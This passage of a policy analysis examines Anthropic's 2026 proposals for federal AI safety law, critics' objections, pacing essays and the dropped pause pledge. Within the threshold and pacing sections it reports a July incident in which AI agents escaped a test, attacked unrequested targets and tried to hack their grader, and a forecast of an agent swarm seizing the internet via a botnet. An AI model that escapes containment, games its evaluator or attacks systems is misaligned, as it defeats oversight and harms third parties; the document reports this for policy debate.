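The attack would have been large enough to fall under SB 1047, which covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. If the model had made the attack possible and the developer had failed to take reasonable care, California could have sought a fine and damages. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such an attack.

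The blackout would not count under SB 53, because the damage is below $1 billion and the law's clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The criminals were directing this one, so the clause would not apply even if the damage had reached $2 billion. California could fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework or lying about its risks, but not for the blackout.

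News reports on Anthropic's October draft mention only that the risk must stem from a cyberattack, so an attack directed by people would probably qualify. But the Commerce Department could not get the model suspended for an attack that had already happened. It would have to convince a judge that an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage was foreseeable and imminent. The blackout would be good evidence that such an attack was foreseeable, but much weaker evidence that it was imminent. If the draft counts each incident separately, as SB 53 does, the department could expect three more blackouts of the same size, causing $2.1 billion of damage in total, and still not meet the test.

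The power company could sue the developer in all three cases. Cimino said the October draft preserves state common law on liability, the judge-made rules that let victims claim compensation for negligence. Those rules would help the company recover its losses from the attack, but would not stop anyone from using the model again.

### Preemption and the June statement

Cimino answered the critics on social media within days of Politico's report. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in his newsletter, thezvi, and argued with it point by point. Cimino said that the draft translated the framework into a bill for offices that had asked for one, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were too new, and Anthropic did not publish principles for legislation on that subject until November. Mowshowitz replied that a company that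 circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. This is a fair point about negotiation, since legislators rarely pass a stricter law than the one the regulated company proposed.

Cimino said that Anthropic wanted preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He compared it with federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where a single national standard replaces state rules. States would give up some authority, but their residents would get a national policy stronger and broader than any one state could enact. States could still protect children and whistleblowers, and ambiguities in the draft would be resolved in the states' favour. He also defended preemption on practical grounds, saying that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law unless it also limited regulation by the states or the federal government.

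Anthropic's draft federal AI safety law met only some of the conditions the company had set in its June statement on state authority. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that the draft contradicted that statement. This slightly overstates the conflict, because the statement was conditional and the draft contains federal rules.

The proposal would take three subjects from the states, roughly the same ones that Anthropic listed in June. But Cimino conceded that the wording needed work, and said Anthropic would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

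The draft did not meet the standard Anthropic set in June, when it said that only a law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures should override the states. The draft required evaluators to register rather than hold a licence, left out the remedies for evaluator shopping and took the slower route to blocking a model. Anthropic can reply that it had offered enforcement methods as options and that going to court was one of them. But a law that consistently takes the lighter option is weaker than the framework's strongest measures. Mowshowitz was therefore right that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Cimino said Anthropic had always required.

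The draft looks better than existing state laws. No state's frontier law lets it ask a judge to suspend a model, and no state requires an outsider to assess how dangerous a model is. But the draft would stop states from later going further than Congress on disclosure, audits or incident reports. Mowshowitz also thought the timing was poor. He expected Democrats to win the House and probably the Senate in November, and he took Meta's withdrawal of $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections as a sign that opponents of regulation were weakening. If he was right about the politics, supporters of strict rules had little reason to accept preemption in October, though waiting would only delay a law if Cimino was right that many members would insist on preemption anyway.

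### The burden of proof

Critics also thought the draft made it too hard for the Commerce Department to persuade a judge. Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, although "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals.

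Mowshowitz rejected the comparison. He argued that a dangerous workplace can injure the people in it, but a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue about it afterwards. He added that workplace safety law already comes close to this, because a court can grant a temporary order without notifying the employer. He thought the June order against Fable 5 had shown that the government would act first anyway, and that a formal procedure with quick access to the courts would be better than an improvised one. He suspected that Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

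Anthropic has a commercial interest in a slow procedure, since the June order kept its best models off the market for about three weeks. It also has a reasonable argument for involving a judge early, because an official who can shut down a model by signing an order can threaten to do so for political reasons. In August a federal court in California found that the defence secretary had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

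As a compromise, Anthropic's June framework would have let the agency act at once in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, but its order would have lapsed after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government could have stopped a model within hours, and an unfairly treated company would have lost days or weeks of sales rather than its business. The draft as Politico described it has no such provision, and Cimino did not explain why. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are closer to the June proposal than Anthropic's own bill is, but they last 45 days unless the developer gets them lifted sooner at a hearing or in court.

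### The threshold

Cimino defended the $1 billion threshold by saying that Anthropic had taken it from California law and that it neither excused companies from liability nor restricted the government's other tools. He also conceded much of the objection by saying it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Borrowing the figure had another weakness, because SB 53 uses it mainly to decide which risks a company must write about, where a high threshold costs the public some information. In the October draft, the same figure would decide whether the government could stop a model.

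Mowshowitz's example was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the threshold would have kept the law from being triggered at all, although any reasonable person would agree that such an incident should be reported. He was probably wrong about reporting, because Cimino said the draft covers a model that breaks containment and reaches outside systems. His argument was stronger on blocking the model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading laboratories had disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. To suspend the model, the Commerce Department would have had to argue that the next incident would be far worse and was about to happen.

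The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill because the government could "still only act on large events". The post notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, so the Commerce Department would learn about a model that escaped from its test environment. A lower figure would help only in part, because both bills also require the danger to be imminent. Legislators who wanted earlier intervention would have to relax that requirement too.

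### Who chooses the evaluator

Under Anthropic's draft, the company chooses the evaluator and pays it. The payment cannot depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants a second contract still has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, when they competed for issuers' business. Mowshowitz added that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside a laboratory. If it missed a danger or played it down, the Commerce Department might never learn enough to go to court.

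Cimino said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping, and that it would soon propose requirements for evaluators based on its own experience with them. But Anthropic had already published several remedies in June, including random assignment and a shared industry fund, and had left them out of the draft. Random assignment would have cost the company little money, but it would have taken away its control over who examines its models. It might also have weakened security, since a company may reasonably worry about giving an unfamiliar organisation access to its most valuable secrets.

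The FRONTIER Act would not end evaluator shopping either. A very large developer would still choose its own licensed assessor, and with only a handful of clients available, an assessor could hardly afford to lose one. The bill relies on the under secretary to spot lenient assessments, redo them and revoke licences. It also relies on the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the assessors remain independent of the industry.

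## Calls to slow frontier development, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow development. Until then, Anthropic had asked governments to require disclosure and testing and, since June, to take the power to block dangerous models, but it had left the speed of development to the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that models were now improving faster than anyone could learn to control them, and that companies should hold back long enough for safety work to catch up.

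Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. He wrote that it had sped up progress drastically since the summer, at Anthropic and elsewhere. The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that companies will not fix the faults in the meantime.

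Amodei had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had real cases to work on. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided that companies spent it on safety. His plan had three steps:

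1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

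Anthropic immediately committed to giving the outside evaluators access, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent. Amodei's reason was that, although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Critics had been saying the same about the company's evidence for years.

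### What Clark and Heck said

On 15 September Clark told NPR that slowing AI was a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). In such a problem, everyone gains if all show restraint, but anyone who shows restraint alone loses. For example, OpenAI and Google could overtake Anthropic if it alone waited three months. If all three waited, their order would stay the same and each would have three more months for safety work.

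A law or a voluntary agreement could solve this kind of problem. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, The Straits Times reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both argued that companies would pace the technology safely without regulation. But each party to a voluntary agreement has a reason to break it quietly, and outsiders would find it hard to notice.

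Heck told a Politico event in Washington on 16 September that nobody could expect AI companies to operate on an "honor code" or mark their own homework, according to the Taiwanese site NOWnews. She also said that Anthropic was in touch with the White House almost daily and was working with Congress on regulation, safeguards and competition with China. Her objection to companies marking their own homework also counts against Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have let each company choose its own evaluator. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

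Clark spoke again on 16 October, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. He found it remarkable that his children's toys were more regulated than the "literal super intelligence" he worked on, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The comparison is accurate for the United States, where a government-approved laboratory must test a children's toy before it goes on sale. No American law requires such testing of a frontier model. But toy testers look for known hazards, such as lead paint and small parts, while researchers still disagree about how to test a model for most of the dangers that worry Clark.

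He compared the industry to Formula One at night, perhaps without brakes, and said that Trump opposed regulation but China did not. He also said that Anthropic wanted companies to develop and share "braking" technologies, and that companies should not make these decisions alone, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. He made these remarks as a representative of the company. He had also recently signed a paper with 21 other AI specialists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calling on states to legislate more actively to prevent an "intelligence explosion", though that signature is better read as his own. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico described on the day Clark spoke in Bangkok, contained nothing on pacing.

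### Europe and China

Cuéllar and Sellitto's work covers the foreign side of Amodei's plan. The title of Sellitto's article on the subject, *Pacing AI without Washington*, suggests he sees ways forward without the federal government.

The European Union's AI Act already covers some of the same ground. It requires developers of the most powerful general models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Anthropic lists the code among the measures it has advocated, alongside the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In Bangkok, Clark named the AI Act as one of the frameworks from which common global rules could grow.

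This support is limited because the code concerns general models, while most of the act regulates particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. Critics also doubt its sincerity. The post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* says Anthropic tried to weaken strong rules in the EU and elsewhere. Both this charge and the public endorsement may be accurate, since a company can lobby to soften a text and then support the result.

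On China, Amodei praised the White House for agreeing to set up a hotline for AI incidents and for encouraging further cooperation. Clark's remark that Beijing does not oppose regulation is somewhat encouraging, but a government can regulate its own companies strictly and still refuse a foreign limit on how fast they advance. Limits on AI development would also be harder to verify than limits on nuclear arms, where satellites can count missile silos. From outside, a data centre training a frontier model looks much like one doing something else.

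### Risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay with an "early outline" of a law built on five principles. The law would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier.

Under the principle on *risk assessment*, a company would assess the risks of a new frontier model before it starts training the model, before its own staff start using it, and before general release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Assessing risks before release matters because a model can escape or be stolen long before customers can buy it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test.

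Anthropic already publishes risk reports, and SB 53 requires it to send California confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory reports with independent audits, but he expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could comply without being candid. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it treats as the real one. Anthropic (2026) lists the two together on its transparency page. Having two documents shows what can happen when a law leaves companies to write their own standards, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since a company will promise less in a document that exposes it to fines.

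For *testing and auditing*, Amodei wants a government agency or government-licensed outside bodies to carry out compulsory tests. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, officials could stop its release, internal use or training under a clearly defined procedure. The October draft would have let a judge suspend a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. "Unacceptable" risk is a much lower threshold, though legislators would still have to define it.

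Anthropic has placed similar restrictions on its own models. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The pause lasts until the company is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its newest products were already earning money when Amodei announced the pause. Mowshowitz says the major laboratories all test their models already, and the hard part is ensuring that a bad result has consequences. Government power to block a model would ensure that if officials were willing to use it.

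The third principle would make *embedded evaluators* compulsory. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have otherwise, which outsiders could hardly have measured. OpenAI has made the same commitment, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with large AI companies, recommends similar steps.

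Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but thinks the laboratories have not delivered the full access they promised because they are protecting their intellectual property. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors bank regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only report what it finds. The comparison will hold only once the evaluators have legal backing.

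### A waiting period before a model builds its successor

Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. He said AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems.

Amodei proposes slowing development by requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of the next generation. The wait would give people time to study the model, and a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

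Anthropic has begun a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a stronger model before using it to work on the next one. The proposed law would require a wait of between 60 and 90 days. Older models could go on helping, so research would slow without stopping. If a company produced a stronger model every four months, a 90-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for three-quarters of the time, and a 14-day wait for about an eighth.

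Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He is right that a wait limits only when a model joins the research, not how much it contributes afterwards. If each model is far more useful than the last, the gains between waits will keep growing. An agency could lengthen the wait, but it would need to notice the acceleration in time.

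The rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic itself decides which of its work qualifies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check where it draws the line. The distinction is also blurred, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better programmer. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's records could check how staff used the model, so the waiting period depends on the evaluators.

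### Limits tied to safety, and a delayed training run

Amodei's last principle would make *pacing* legally enforceable. If a model reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level, the authorities could stop its training or deployment until it met them.

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He said no incident had caused the delay.

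Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, with more than 100 to follow, including some senior team leaders. It built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and it began replacing outside software with its own. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry.

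Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the work is good enough. The company's stock market prospectus of 26 October is better evidence for the delay. It said Anthropic had recently put off a training run "for more than a month", and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed. But the prospectus also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when the essay presented it as news.

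Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. In October he had written that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. The new delay is modest by comparison.

### The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February

The fifth principle closely resembles Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, in which the company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that promise nine months before Amodei asked Congress to impose a similar requirement on everyone.

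Anthropic published the rewritten policy on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei and Heck met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. In it, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company replaced its hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and said it would grade its own progress on them, according to a news report that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. It would still delay a dangerous model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios for the phrase.

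A spokeswoman told Time that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in federal policy, and denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). The denial is plausible, because the two limits the Pentagon wanted removed were in Anthropic's contract terms and were unrelated to this policy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", and that its policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now.

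Anthropic's reasoning in February is compatible with its requests in November. If pausing alone is pointless or harmful, the remedy is a law that makes everyone pause, which is what Clark meant by a collective action problem. But the February policy also shows the limits of voluntary steps. Anthropic could wait six weeks because its lead was longer than that. If a rival caught up in January, the policy would allow Anthropic to continue. State laws hold a company to its current safety plan, so when Anthropic weakened its plan in February, it also reduced what those laws could require of it.

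### A federal minimum

Amodei also changed the company's position on state laws. In June Anthropic had wanted "surgical" preemption, in which a strong federal law would replace state rules on the few subjects it covered. In November he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that "states should be free to go further in most areas".

If Congress required a 60-day wait before a new model could help build the next, and New York wanted 90 days, New York's rule would not apply under the June approach because Congress had dealt with the subject. Under the November approach, the longer wait would apply in New York. The words "in most areas" leave room for exceptions, which lobbyists could exploit when Congress drafts the text.

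Amodei also wanted to keep existing liability rules, so a company that obeyed the new law would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. This was consistent with Anthropic's statements on SB 1047 and the Illinois liability shield. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the October draft, strongly agreed with Amodei on liability and the states.

### Objections from supporters of a ban

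In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and halt advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Casar responded to the November essay by saying that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, made a more technical objection. They argued that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do, so a regulator who judges models one at a time will approve some dangerous ones. The result could be "a sort of safety-washing", in which companies take the same risks with official approval. The objection is serious because all five principles rely on somebody being able to assess a model. It also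 applies to a permanent ban, because officials would have to decide when a model had become superintelligent. A temporary halt to all advanced training would largely avoid the problem.

Amodei had argued against a halt in the November essay, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei did not explain why he believes companies can build it safely, or how Anthropic would find out that this was wrong. He also wanted to know whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition rests on China and how much on the benefits he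 expects.

### Objections to a rule for incumbents

In the Washington Examiner article *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argued that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. After the second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let the incumbents write them and, in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, "close the club behind them". He added that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch.

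A company like Argil would have no duties under the five principles unless it built a frontier model. The waiting period would also set back the leading laboratory most, because a rival a few months behind would gain time to catch up while the leader held back its new model. The other requirements would favour incumbents, because secure clusters and resident evaluators cost a newcomer nearly as much as they cost Google, and the newcomer has less money. A legislator concerned about this could have the government pay for a new entrant's evaluations.

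Le Pogam's worry about officials is well founded, and Anthropic has had more reason than most to share it since the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 in June. But officials issued that order without any law on frontier models. The clear procedures Amodei asks for would restrict officials more than they are restricted now, provided that Congress also stopped them from using other powers to avoid those procedures.

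### The White House and the rest of the industry

Trump dismissed the fears behind the September essay as a hoax and rejected new rules. His administration wants the industry to police itself. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was eager to push back on negative talk about AI before the midterm elections. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials saw the heads of AI companies as a political liability.

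Other companies gave the administration an argument for self-regulation. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had enough commercial reason and legal responsibility to make its products safe, and that it had delayed releases on its own. Anthropic's six-week delay was also voluntary. But each company chose how long to wait, and the next may choose not to wait at all. Amodei wrote that no one should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution". On China, he answered that the United States had other ways to slow its rival, such as chip controls, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

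Neither essay led the administration to change its position publicly. Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

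Lori Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Amodei's new position on state laws matches hers, though a sceptic could say he adopted it once it was clear who would be writing the bill.

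Amodei had promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the November essay very good, but said that Anthropic must be "judged on the basis of its actions", and that the only federal safety bill it had supported did none of what Amodei described. As a test, he suggested that someone write a strong bill and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. He predicted that Anthropic would go on opposing strong laws in practice, but said he would love to be wrong.

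It is not yet clear who would handle such a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their powers. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen to remain Democratic leader. Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. More than two dozen House members from both parties belong to a new caucus on AI safety and innovation.

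Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, including at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The states may well pass laws first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Anthropic will have to say which state bills it supports.
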